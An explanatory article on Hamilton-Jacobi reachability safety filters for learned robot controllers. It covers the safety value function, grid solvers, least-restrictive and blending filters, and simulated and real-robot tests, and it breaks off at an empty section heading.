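# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as a safety filter for learned robot controllers

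## What is a safety filter, and where did this one come from?

A safety filter is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each command and changes any that could lead to a failure the robot could no longer prevent, such as a collision or a fall. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, is one way to build such a filter. For every state a robot can be in, it computes whether any course of action can still avoid failure and, if so, which action to take. The theory behind it began in the 1950s with work on missiles and aircraft. Roboticists now use it to put limits on neural-network controllers, whose behaviour is hard to guarantee.

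### Good on average is not enough

A learned controller is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error scored by a numerical reward, often in simulation. It can become very good at its task, but its performance is known only in the situations it has met. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that small changes between training and testing conditions can disrupt neural-network controllers. A simulator always differs somewhat from a physical machine. Early demonstrations on real hardware dealt with this by removing the danger. A trained pilot stood by to take over a learning helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor flew inside a safety net.

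Penalizing collisions during training is a weak way to prevent them. Suppose the controller loses 100 points for a collision and gains 2 points per trip by taking a shortcut close to an obstacle. If the shortcut causes a crash on fewer than one trip in 50, it raises the controller's average score, so training will favour it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points lowers that threshold to one trip in 5,000 but does not remove the trade-off. Nor does any penalty give assurance about states the robot never visited in training. Fisac and colleagues raise the same objection to an early scheme that weighted the expected reward by the risk of reaching an "error state", which left the learner plenty of freedom but gave no guarantee. *The Safety Filter*, a survey by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), instead treats avoiding failure as a hard requirement for robots whose failures are unacceptable, to be met before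 considering how well the robot does its job.

### A robot and a pillar

Picture a legged robot walking down a narrow corridor towards a pillar. Its *state*, x, is the list of numbers that suffices to predict how it will move. A full model would include every joint angle and the tilt of the body, but here two numbers will do: the distance to the pillar and the walking speed. The *action*, u, is whatever the controller can set afresh at each control step, in this case how hard to speed up or brake. The *disturbance*, d, stands for everything that the model leaves out, such as a shove, a slippery tile, a worn motor or plain modelling error. Hsu and colleagues write the motion from one control step to the next as

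x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),

where k counts the steps. Nobody knows d in advance, so the designer assumes a *disturbance bound*, the largest push or model error that the analysis has to allow for.

The *failure set* contains the states that the robot must never enter, which here are those where it touches the pillar. The *nominal controller* does the task. It might be a neural network trained to walk to the far end of the corridor, and it may or may not have learned to avoid the pillar. The *fallback policy* is a second controller whose only task is to keep the robot out of the failure set, and in this corridor it brakes. Safety means that x_k stays outside the failure set at every future step, for every sequence of disturbances within the bound.

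That definition covers the whole future, so the robot's current distance from an obstacle isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is half a metre at 1 m/s and 2 metres at 2 m/s. If it is 1.5 metres from the pillar, it can stop with a metre to spare at the lower speed, but at the higher speed a collision is already unavoidable. A distance sensor gives the same reading in both cases. A fixed rule such as "brake within 2 metres" stops the faster robot in time, but it also halts a robot moving at 0.2 m/s, which could stop in 2 centimetres. If a slippery floor reduces the maximum braking to 0.8 m/s², the faster robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and the rule no longer prevents a collision.

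The robot must therefore avoid more states than the failures themselves. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a car that steers wrongly for a fraction of a second and, though still on the road, may already be certain to leave it. The *safe set* consists of the states from which some controller can still avoid failure despite the worst disturbance within the bound. The remaining states, failures included, make up the *backward reachable tube*. For the walking robot, a one-line algebraic formula gives the boundary between the two. Such a formula seldom exists for a machine that can also turn, tilt and stumble, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the boundary numerically, using a safety value function that is positive exactly on the safe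 set.

Finding a region in which the robot can stay safe is usually easy, but finding one large enough to work in is hard. A robot that never moves, for example, hits no pillars, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return it because it does nothing.

### Monitor, decide, intervene

At each control step the nominal controller proposes an action, and the filter does three things with it.

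1. It monitors: from the current state and the proposed action, it works out where the robot could be one step later, allowing for any disturbance within the bound.
2. It decides whether the fallback policy could still keep the robot out of the failure set from all of those places.
3. It intervenes if the answer is no, by replacing or adjusting the action. Otherwise the action goes to the motors untouched.

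Suppose the robot is walking down the corridor at 2 m/s, with ten control steps a second, and is 2.3 metres from the pillar. On a dry floor, it needs 2 metres to stop. The network outputs a command to keep walking. After one step, the robot would be 2.1 metres from the pillar and could still stop in time, so the filter allows the command. At the next step, the network outputs the same command. That would leave only 1.9 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the pillar.

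The guarantee follows by induction. If the fallback policy works from the starting state, and the filter passes only actions after which the fallback will still work, then the fallback remains available at every later step, even if the robot never uses it. Hsu and colleagues prove this as a general theorem about safety filters, and it holds for every possible nominal controller, including one designed to crash the robot.

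The theorem depends on the model and the disturbance bound, so it no longer applies if a shove exceeds that bound. Hsu and colleagues answer critics who say such methods promise an impossible "absolute safety" by pointing out that a guarantee only rules out a certain kind of failure under stated conditions. Car makers call the list of such conditions an operational design domain. This answers the logical objection, but engineers must still show that the robot stays within the conditions. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, notes that a correct optimisation is not enough for a working filter, which must also meet the robot's control deadlines, use state estimates that are fresh enough, and have a feasible alternative ready when it rejects a command.

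The theorem assumes nothing about the nominal controller, so the same filter can work with many different controllers. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the commands may come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a person, and *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies the idea to human drivers in motorsport. An engineer can retrain the network for a new task without redoing the safety analysis, and can let it learn by trial and error on the physical robot. In principle, an ideal filter blocks only actions that would take the robot out of the safe set, so the nominal controller can still choose the best safe behaviour. But Hsu and colleagues note that nobody can compute the ideal filter for most robots of practical interest, and that every real filter gives up some freedom, robustness or generality.

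### From pursuit games to robots

The mathematics comes from Rufus Isaacs, who joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when it mainly did military research for the US Air Force. His colleagues were looking for the best way for a missile to chase an aircraft, and each scheme they proposed failed against some manoeuvre of the target. Isaacs recalled concluding that the question had no answer unless one also asked how the aircraft could best escape (quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*). His first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951. In one of its games, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot.

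Fellow mathematicians told Isaacs his work was "Too hard" or "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected the 1951 paper, which he later considered understandable. He went on to write research memoranda such as *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954), which examined how to define a differential game, a contest in which the players steer a system that moves continuously in time. The theory appeared only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book in 1965, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003).

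A safety problem can be treated as a pursuit game in which the robot's controller is the evader, the disturbance is the pursuer, and entering the failure set counts as capture. A disturbance such as wind has no intent, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the pursuer represents whichever possible disturbance is worst for the chosen control. Isaacs also supplied the step that makes the game computable. Whether the pursuer catches the evader is a yes-or-no question, which he called a game of kind. He replaced it with a game of degree, in which the pursuer tries to make the closest approach as small as possible and the evader tries to make it as large as possible. If the closest approach under best play stays above the capture radius, the evader escapes, and the best strategies for the second game also win the first.

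Turning this into a dependable computation took decades. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005), Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin proved that the solution of a single partial differential equation describes the states from which the pursuer can force a capture within a given time. The method takes its name from the equation's family, which is named after the nineteenth-century mathematicians Hamilton and Jacobi. Earlier versions either produced solutions with jumps, which computers approximate badly, or gave wrong answers for some awkwardly shaped problems. One source of error was scoring the game only at the final moment, since an evader could then enter the forbidden region and leave it before time ran out. The 2005 proof avoids this error by letting the pursuer freeze the motion.

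In their air traffic example, failure means two aircraft coming within five miles of each other, and the region to keep clear extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. The new solution also gives information about states outside the doomed region, where the robot is still safe but may soon need to act, and this is more useful for a safety filter. Mitchell and colleagues called the doomed region a backward reachable set. Later writers, including Bansal and colleagues, use "set" only for states that lead to failure at exactly a given time. They use "tube", the relevant term for safety, for states that lead to failure at any time up to then.

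In the 2010s a Berkeley group that included Claire Tomlin, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, applied the computation to robots that were still learning. The learning algorithm could choose any action in the interior of the safe set, and the computed safe action took over at the edge. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, described three weaknesses of the existing versions. A cautious disturbance bound shrinks the region in which the robot can learn, a bound that proves too small cancels the guarantee, and a learner without information about the danger zone may keep steering into it, so that control switches back and forth. The paper addressed the first two by estimating the disturbance from flight data and acting more cautiously when the measurements disagreed with the model. Fisac and colleagues developed this into a general framework,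 which they used to have a quadrotor learn to fly a vertical path close to the ground without crashing.

### Two rival designs

By then other researchers had built safety filters on different mathematics, and the surveys by Hsu's and Wabersich's teams compare them with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set. The filter limits how fast this function can decrease, and tightens the limit as the robot nears the edge of the set, so the robot slows its approach. A predictive safety filter searches at every control step for a short backup plan that begins with the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe. If it finds none, it changes the action. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does most of its computation in advance and is designed to find the largest possible safe set. A barrier function is quick to apply but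 hard to find. A predictive filter needs no explicit description of the safe set, but it must plan while the robot is moving.

Wabersich and colleagues tested all three filters on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a command that pushed at full torque one way and then the other for six seconds to break the limits on angle and speed. Every filter kept the pendulum within the limits. The reachability filter took about a minute to compute on a laptop and had a clearly larger safe set than the barrier function, but the barrier function removed the rapid switching at the edge of the set. The predictive filter changed the command least when it planned twenty steps ahead and most when it planned only two, and it needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running. However, a pendulum has only two state variables, and this one had no disturbance. The computation needed for reachability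 on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Mitchell and colleagues found it already slow with four or five.

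## How does the safety value function tell that a state is already lost?

For the robot walking towards a pillar, we could separate safe states from lost ones by comparing the distance left with the stopping distance. The safety value function, V(x), extends that comparison to robots whose stopping distance can't be written as a formula. V(x) is the smallest margin from failure that the robot will ever have if it starts in state x, acts as safely as possible and meets the worst disturbance within the bound. If V(x) is positive, the robot can stay out of the failure set forever, but if it is zero or negative, no controller can rule out failure.

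### From the present margin to the worst one

The calculation starts with a *margin function*, l(x), which depends only on the current state. It is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For collisions, engineers usually choose the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle when the robot is outside it and minus the penetration depth when the robot is inside. The function can also account for the robot's size. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulates a small wheeled robot among round obstacles and widens the failure set by 0.17 m so that the robot can be treated as a point.

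Now let the robot move, and keep the lowest margin it has along the way:

J = the minimum of l(x(s)) over all future times s.

If J is zero or negative, the robot entered the failure set at some moment. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) points out that leaving the set afterward makes no difference. Because J is a minimum rather than a running total like the rewards used in training, nothing the robot does at other times can offset a crash.

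The path depends on the controller's actions and on the disturbance, so J has no fixed value until both are settled. The pursuit game settles them, with J as the score that the controller tries to raise and the disturbance, its adversary, tries to lower:

V(x) = min over disturbance strategies of max over control signals of J.

The adversary can respond instantly to the controller's current action, but not to future actions. Under such a *nonanticipative* strategy, the adversary must respond to two control signals with the same disturbance for as long as the signals agree. This deliberately gives the adversary a small advantage. The doctoral thesis *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that a guarantee against this adversary also holds against any less informed one.

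The backward reachable tube is the set of states with V(x) ≤ 0, and the safe set is all other states. Some writers, including Derajić, count V(x) = 0 as safe. The two conventions differ only for a robot that would come to rest exactly touching the wall.

### One step at a time, from the end

Taken literally, the definition calls for a search over every possible future. Dynamic programming avoids the search by splitting the future into the present moment and everything after it. The worst margin the robot will ever have is either the margin it has now or the worst margin it will have from the next step on, whichever is smaller. The controller cannot change the first of these, but it can choose the action that leads to the best next state. Leaving out disturbances for a moment, this gives

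V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

Hsu and colleagues write the full version, with the disturbance included and the steps numbered up to a last step H, as

V_k(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }, with V_H(x) = l(x).

The adversary again has the advantage, because it chooses d after the controller has chosen u. At the last step, the value is just the margin, since no steps remain. One step earlier, the value is also zero or below at every state from which the adversary can force a failure in one step. Two steps before the end, the same is true of states from which it can force a failure in two. The region of lost states grows outward from the failure set in this way until it reaches states from which the controller can always avoid failure.

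A real robot moves continuously, so the theory shrinks the step to nothing. Over a short time Δt, the state moves by f·Δt, where f now stands for the state's rate of change. The value at the new state and time differs from V(x,t) by roughly Δt times (∂V/∂t + ∇V·f). Put that into the recursion, subtract V(x,t) from both sides, let Δt shrink, and the result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

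min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x,t) } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x),

where

H(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

(This H, the Hamiltonian, has nothing to do with the step number above, and T is the time at which the game ends.)

The gradient ∇V lists one slope for each state variable, showing how much V would rise if that variable increased a little. Multiplying each slope by its variable's rate of change and adding the products gives ∇V·f, the rate at which V changes because the robot is moving. The Hamiltonian is the best such rate the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance.

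The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes at a fixed state as t approaches T. It is never negative, because with less time left there are fewer chances to fail.

The other half, l(x) − V(x,t), is the robot's current margin minus the worst margin it will have from now on. Derajić describes it as the distance that the robot's dynamics take away from the geometric clearance. It is also never negative, because the minimum over time includes the present moment.

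Setting the smaller of the two halves to zero covers two cases. If the second half is zero, the robot is at its closest approach now and V equals l. If the first half is zero, the closest approach may still lie ahead, and V stays constant as long as both sides play their best. *MADR* (2025), which trains neural networks to approximate V, explains that the inequality, unlike a plain equation, keeps a state in the failure set marked as unsafe at all earlier times. Without the inequality, Weekly and Bayen (2026) note in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, the values at safe states could rise, and the result would no longer describe the tube.

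V is technically difficult to work with because it usually has creases, where it has no single slope. For example, a car heading straight for a pillar can pass it equally well on the left or the right, so V has a crease at that state. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity solution*, a generalised solution that is still unique despite the creases.

If the game runs for long enough, V usually stops depending on how much time is left. The term ∂V/∂t then disappears, leaving

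min{ H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x) } = 0.

Safety filters normally use this converged V(x) because a value computed for a two-second game guarantees safety for only those two seconds, and the robot may be about to crash when they end.

### How the slopes choose the fallback action

The Hamiltonian already contains a search for the best action, so the same calculation supplies the fallback policy:

u*(x) = the action u that maximises the minimum over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

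The fallback takes whichever action makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, under the worst disturbance. It doesn't need to plan a route, because the slopes of V already reflect everything that could happen later.

Fisac and colleagues prove that this is enough. Neither half of the converged inequality can be negative, so H is at least zero wherever V has a gradient. Some action therefore keeps V from decreasing under any disturbance within the bound. A robot that starts with V = 0.3 m can keep a margin of 0.3 m indefinitely, and the same holds for any nonnegative V.

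The fallback action is often extreme. If a car drives at constant speed and can only steer, its steering affects only the heading, so the best action depends only on the value function's slope with respect to heading. The tutorial by Bansal and colleagues shows that the car should steer as hard as possible, with the sign of that slope determining the direction. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) warn in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that such all-or-nothing commands make a real robot jerk. Designers decide separately when to apply the fallback and whether to soften it.

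### A robot, a wall and a brake

Derajić illustrates the theory with a robot driving straight at a wall, because V has an exact formula in this case. Here x now stands for only the distance to the wall, v is the speed of approach and a is the strongest braking available. The state is the pair (x, v), and the margin function is l = x. There is no disturbance yet.

If the robot is standing still or backing away, it is already as close to the wall as it ever needs to be, and V = x. If it is approaching, the best it can do is brake fully, which takes v²/(2a) metres. Its closest approach is what remains:

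V = x − v²/(2a) for v above zero.

At v = 2 m/s and a = 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 4/8 = 0.5 m, so every state less than 0.5 m from the wall is already lost. From 0.8 m away, V = 0.3, and the robot can stop 30 cm short of the wall. From 0.3 m away, V = −0.2. The robot hasn't hit the wall yet, but it needs another 20 cm to stop and will hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s even under full braking.

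The formula should also pass the test that full braking keeps V constant. The slope of V is 1 along the distance axis and −v/a along the speed axis. If the robot brakes at some rate b, the distance changes at −v and the speed at −b, so

rate of change of V = −v + (v/a)·b.

When b = a, the two terms cancel and V stays constant. Starting from 0.8 m at 2 m/s, a quarter of a second of full braking leaves the robot 0.425 m from the wall at 1 m/s. Its stopping distance is now 0.125 m, so V is still 0.3. Braking at half strength would instead make V fall at first by 1 metre per second, and coasting would make it fall by 2. No available action makes V rise, because the stopping distance can't shrink by more than the distance the robot travels. Full braking is therefore the fallback action, and the best achievable rate, H, is zero. Since l − V equals the stopping distance, which is positive, the smaller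 of H and l − V is zero, as the inequality requires.

Suppose a disturbance can push the robot towards the wall with up to 1 m/s² of acceleration. In the worst case, only 3 m/s² of braking is left, and the doomed zone at 2 m/s grows from 0.5 m to 0.67 m.

### Filling in the grid

For most robots there is no such formula, so a computer works out V numerically at a grid of sample states. Derajić describes the standard procedure, which runs backward in time:

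1. Set the stored value at every grid point to l(x).
2. At each point, estimate the slopes of V from neighbouring values, then find the best action against the worst disturbance. This gives H.
3. Add H·Δt to the stored value.
4. If the result is larger than l(x), reduce it to l(x).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values change by less than a small tolerance.

The result is a table, and while the robot is running, the filter interpolates between the nearest entries to get V and its slopes. The edge of the tube is where the stored values pass through zero, so the solver never has to trace it. Doomed regions around two obstacles can therefore grow and merge without special treatment, as they do when the gap between them is too narrow for a car to steer through.

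The wall shows what convergence looks like. For a robot approaching at 2 m/s with 4 m/s² of braking, the value depends on how far back from the end of the game the solver has worked:

| Time covered | V at 2 m/s | Lost within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | x | 0 m |
| 0.1 s | x − 0.18 | 0.18 m |
| 0.25 s | x − 0.375 | 0.375 m |
| 0.5 s | x − 0.5 | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | x − 0.5 | 0.5 m |

After half a second the robot has either stopped or crashed, so a longer game doesn't change the values. At 4 m/s the values would take one second to settle.

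Borquez's wheeled robot is a more realistic case. It drives at a fixed 0.3 m/s, turns at up to 0.75 radians per second and may drift by up to 0.03 m/s in any direction. It moves in a 2 by 5.6 metre enclosure with four obstacles, and its state is its two position coordinates and its heading. Borquez used a grid of 101 × 281 × 181 points, spaced 2 cm and 2 degrees apart. The grid has about 5.1 million points and takes up about 20 megabytes at four bytes per point. The values converged once the game covered one second.

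Each additional state variable multiplies the size of the grid by the number of points along the new axis, an exponential growth known as the *curse of dimensionality*. With 100 points per axis, three variables need a million cells, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. A single copy of the six-variable table would fill four terabytes. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates make up 12 variables, so even a crude grid with ten points per axis would need a trillion cells. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and Derajić at roughly five or six.

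A finer grid also takes more computing time, because it has more cells and requires more time steps. To remain stable, the solver must take steps short enough that changes in V travel less than one cell per step (Weekly and Bayen allow three quarters of a cell), so smaller cells require shorter steps. Their program, written for a graphics processor and run on a single workstation card, solved a three-variable pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51, which is nearly 14 times as long for about 7 times as many cells.

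This calculation used to take minutes or hours. At these speeds, a robot with a very simple model can recompute its tube while it moves. But the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", and recommend other methods above four variables. For a rocket model with six, Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V instead of using a grid.

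Grid methods compute the value function only up to numerical error, which can be noticeable, although *MADR* says they can compute it exactly. On a standard three-variable test, the tubes from Weekly and Bayen's program and from an established library differed by four cells out of about 11,200. On the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's tube was initially 7.1 to 7.5% smaller, because the two programs smoothed the solution differently and estimated values beyond the edge of the grid differently. When both programs used the same methods for these steps, the sizes agreed to within 0.6%. Two correct solvers may therefore disagree about whether a robot near the edge of a tube is safe or already lost, which is a good reason to have the filter intervene before V reaches 0.

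### What has to be true for the sign to be right

V is computed from a model of the robot, so its sign is reliable for the physical robot only if the model is correct, the real disturbance stays within the assumed bound, the robot's state is known accurately, the failure set includes everything the robot must avoid, and the fallback can act immediately.

If the assumed bound is too low, a lost state can appear safe. In the wall example, with an assumed push of at most 1 m/s², a robot 0.7 m away and moving at 2 m/s has V just above zero. If the real push is 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.8 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s even with optimal braking. Fisac and colleagues found, however, that the bound need not hold everywhere. If it holds at every state on a single contour of V, at zero or any higher level, the fallback can keep the robot from crossing that contour, even if the bound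 is wrong elsewhere. This helps when the model is poor only in some places, but someone still has to identify those places.

Looking up V assumes that the robot knows its state, but robots estimate their position and speed from noisy sensors. Paudel and Borquez give two reasons why looking up V at the estimated state is unsound. The true state may already be inside the tube when the estimate reaches the tube's edge. The estimation error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a safety margin that covers it now may not cover it later. A larger fixed margin would help, but it would also restrict the robot more than necessary where its estimate is good.

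One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the state and treat surprising measurements as another move by the adversary. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a standard filter relied on the state estimate. The guarantee is weaker, because it gives a chosen probability of being outside the failure set at each instant but not over a whole journey. The larger state also makes the curse of dimensionality worse. For a car with three uncertain state variables, the calculation needs three estimates and six numbers to describe their errors, which is far too many for a grid.

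A table of V is valid only for the obstacles in the failure set used to compute it, which is a problem for any robot that moves through places it has not seen before. If someone later leaves a box in the corridor, V can stay positive until the robot hits it. Derajić points out that every new observation would require a new solution, and therefore uses grid solvers only in advance, to produce training data for neural networks. Weekly and Bayen want to recompute the table at every control step instead. They have demonstrated this in a simulation that assigned six drones to wildfires in changing wind, but they leave comparing it with a precomputed table in a robot's safety filter to future work.

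Real controllers also act at intervals, so they can't always switch to the fallback at the exact moment V reaches zero, as the mathematics assumes. If a robot coasts towards the wall at 2 m/s and checks V ten times a second, V falls by 0.2 m between checks, so it can go from 0.1 m to −0.1 m before the filter can brake.

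## When does the filter take over, and what does it do then?

The fallback action keeps V from falling, so a robot that always took it would stay safe but get very little done. A robot standing 5 metres from the wall has V = 5 m, and any movement towards the wall lowers V, so a controller that never let V fall would never let the robot move closer. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that the pure reachability policy forbids any approach to the failure set, even when the robot is in no danger. A filter therefore needs a rule for when to override the nominal controller and how much of the nominal action to keep.

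### Switching at the edge

The least-restrictive filter waits as long as it can:

- if V(x) > 0, apply the nominal action;
- if V(x) = 0, apply the fallback action u*(x).

Suppose the robot starts with V above zero. Its state moves continuously and V has no jumps, so V can't become negative without first reaching zero. At zero the fallback takes over and keeps V from decreasing under any disturbance within the bound. V therefore never drops below zero, whatever the nominal controller does. The current margin l is never smaller than V, so the robot never enters an obstacle.

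Wabersich and colleagues trace this argument to Nagumo's 1942 theorem. If a region has a smooth edge, a state stays inside it exactly when its velocity at every point of the edge points inward or along the edge. The gradient ∇V points straight into the safe set, so the condition is ∇V · f ≥ 0, which the fallback satisfies. The theorem restricts motion only at the edge, so the filter can leave the nominal controller alone everywhere else.

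The argument also holds on any higher contour of V, so a designer can switch at a small positive value, V = ε. Wabersich and colleagues used ε = 0.02 in their pendulum simulation to allow for numerical error. A buffer also helps when a controller switches late because it acts only at intervals.

### Why the switch is rough

The fallback tends towards extreme commands, such as steering as hard as possible, because in most robot models the action affects the rate of change of V linearly, and a linear function over a range is largest at one end. The fallback also doesn't take the nominal controller's command into account, so a car that needs only slightly more steering to miss a pillar steers as hard as possible.

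The switching itself adds chatter. Once the fallback has lifted V above zero, the rule returns control to the nominal controller, which may still be steering toward the obstacle. V drops to zero, the fallback takes over again, and the motors receive alternating commands. In continuous time the switches can become infinitely frequent (Zeno behaviour), and the rule no longer defines a proper command. Wabersich and colleagues recommend keeping the fallback on for a short time after each switch. They used 0.01 seconds for a simple switching filter on the pendulum, and its commands still chattered. A longer hold reduces both the chatter and the nominal controller's time in control.

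Sudden overrides are worse when a person is driving. *Safety with Agency* calls this design a "last-resort" filter and argues that its jerky corrections can surprise drivers and weaken their sense of control. The paper's own motorsport filter therefore intervenes more gradually.

### The full set of safe actions

At the edge of the tube, the fallback may not be the only safe action. Borquez and colleagues therefore work out every action that is safe at a given state. Writing d* for the worst disturbance, the set U_safe(x) contains

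- every available action, if V(x) > 0;
- the actions for which ∇V · f(x, u, d*) = 0, if V(x) = 0;
- no actions, if V(x) < 0.

Inside the safe set, any action is safe for an instant because the filter can still correct it a moment later. At the edge, the action must keep V from falling. The condition there is "= 0" rather than "≥ 0" because no action can make V rise against the worst disturbance.

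A filter then consists of two choices. The designer picks a *projection set*, which can be any part of U_safe(x), and a measure of distance between actions, usually the squared difference. At each moment the filter applies the action in the projection set that is closest to the nominal one. Borquez and colleagues prove that every filter of this form keeps the robot safe, and they build three:

| Filter | When V > 0 | When V = 0 |
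|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | nominal action | fallback action |
| Smooth least restrictive | nominal action | closest action to nominal with ∇V · f = 0 |
| Smooth blending | closest action to nominal with ∇V · f ≥ −γV | same rule, which becomes ∇V · f = 0 |

Here f is evaluated under the worst disturbance, and the designer chooses the positive number γ. If the action enters the robot model linearly, both smooth filters only have to solve a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

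The smooth least-restrictive filter has less freedom than its name suggests. In the wall example, let u be the braking command as a share of full braking, so that u = 1 means full braking. The rate of change of V is then

dV/dt = −v(1 − u).

At V = 0, this rate is zero only if u = 1, so the filter must brake fully, as the least-restrictive filter does. More generally, the best achievable rate at the edge is zero, so an action qualifies only if it achieves the same rate as the fallback. Several actions can do so when a robot has more than one input. For example, an airship that must climb at full speed to clear an obstacle may still be free to turn if turning doesn't affect V.

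### Braking before the edge

The blending filter gains more freedom by acting earlier. It limits how fast V may fall, and the limit tightens as V approaches zero. For the wall, the condition is

−v(1 − u) ≥ −γV, or u ≥ 1 − γV/v.

A robot 1 metre from the wall, moving at 2 m/s with full braking of 4 m/s², needs half a metre to stop. That leaves half a metre to spare, so V = 0.5 m. With γ = 1 per second, the filter requires u ≥ 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, or three quarters of full braking. The least-restrictive filter would let the robot coast for another half metre and then apply full braking.

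The choice of γ determines how early the filter acts. If the nominal controller coasts at 2 m/s, braking begins when V falls to v/γ:

| γ (per second) | Braking begins at | Braking required 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 m | 87.5% |
| 1 | 2.5 m | 75% |
| 4 | 1 m | none yet |
| 10 | 0.7 m | none yet |
| Least-restrictive filter | 0.5 m | none yet |

A robot that approaches from far away under the γ = 1 filter never faces the 75% requirement, because it has already slowed down by the time it gets that close. From 2.5 metres onward, V halves every 0.7 seconds, and the braking peaks at about 1.25 m/s², less than a third of the maximum. However, the approach takes longer. A least-restrictive robot would travel the same 2.5 metres and stop at the wall in 1.5 seconds. After the same time, the blended one is still about half a metre away and moving at 0.55 m/s.

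The blending condition, ∇V · f ≥ −γV, always has a solution in the safe set, because the fallback keeps the left side at zero or above and the right side is never positive there. Engineers can therefore change γ while the robot is running without recomputing V or losing the guarantee. As γ grows, the filter behaves more like the smooth least-restrictive one. As γ approaches zero, V can hardly fall, and the robot behaves as conservatively as one that always uses the fallback.

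### A rocket, a blimp and a wheeled robot

Borquez and colleagues tried the three filters on a simulated rocket, a simulated blimp and a real wheeled robot.

The rocket had to reach a landing zone within one second. This reverses the usual problem, so the computation finds the states from which the rocket can still arrive in time, and the filter keeps it among them. The nominal controller planned ahead to save thrust and reduce the distance to the zone, but it did not get there in time. All the filters brought the rocket into the zone or very close to it. With most of them, the rocket ended slightly outside because the simulation's small time steps delayed the switch.

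The fallback alone had the highest total cost, because it ran both components of thrust at their limits. The least-restrictive filter lowered the cost, the smooth version lowered it further, and blending with a well-chosen γ did best. With γ = 0.05, the blended rocket behaved almost as if the fallback were flying it. The cost dropped as γ rose to about 1, then increased slowly, because a rocket that is allowed close to the edge needs corrections there that add to the cost. The fallback alone produced little jerk, since it seldom moved from one extreme to the other. The least-restrictive filter produced a lot, so most of the jerk came from switching between controllers.

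The blimp flew at 2 m/s through a 10 by 10 by 5 metre space filled with spherical obstacles. It could climb or descend at up to 1 m/s, and wind could push it sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. Its nominal controller headed for the goal and ignored the obstacles. Both filters that act only at the edge let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles, because the grid and the time steps delayed the switch until V was negative. Blending kept the blimp clear of the obstacles at both settings tested. With γ = 4 it passed fairly close to them, while with γ = 0.75 the filter pushed it away so strongly that it took a long, winding path.

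On the wheeled robot, a Turtlebot, the two edge filters took over at V = 0.05 instead of zero to avoid switching late, and neither let the robot hit anything. The least-restrictive filter turned the robot as sharply as possible, while the smooth filter used less control effort and produced less jerk. The robot's only input is its turning rate, so in exact theory the smooth filter has almost no choice of input at the edge. Its advantage probably comes partly from the approximations in a working filter, such as storing the value function on a grid.

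The Turtlebot stayed farther from the obstacles with blending, and farthest with γ = 0.5. However, γ = 0.5 produced more jerk and used more control effort than γ = 2, so a more cautious setting is not necessarily smoother. Blending solves an optimisation problem at every step, whereas the least-restrictive filter only looks up an action, but the extra computation did not noticeably affect the robot.

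Borquez and colleagues recommend blending with a high γ or, as a second choice, the smooth least-restrictive filter, which takes less computation. Their tests support this recommendation when the goal is to avoid late, jerky corrections. But the tests cover only a few scenarios and use deliberately poor nominal controllers, so they are weak evidence of how the filters would compare when the nominal controller already avoids most obstacles.

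All three filters also use only present information. Wabersich and colleagues calculated what an ideal filter would do on their pendulum if it were given every future command. It overrode the command for the first 1.8 seconds and made no changes after that. Its total change to the commands was far smaller than that of any practical filter, so making the smallest change at each instant doesn't minimize the total change.

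### When V has no single slope

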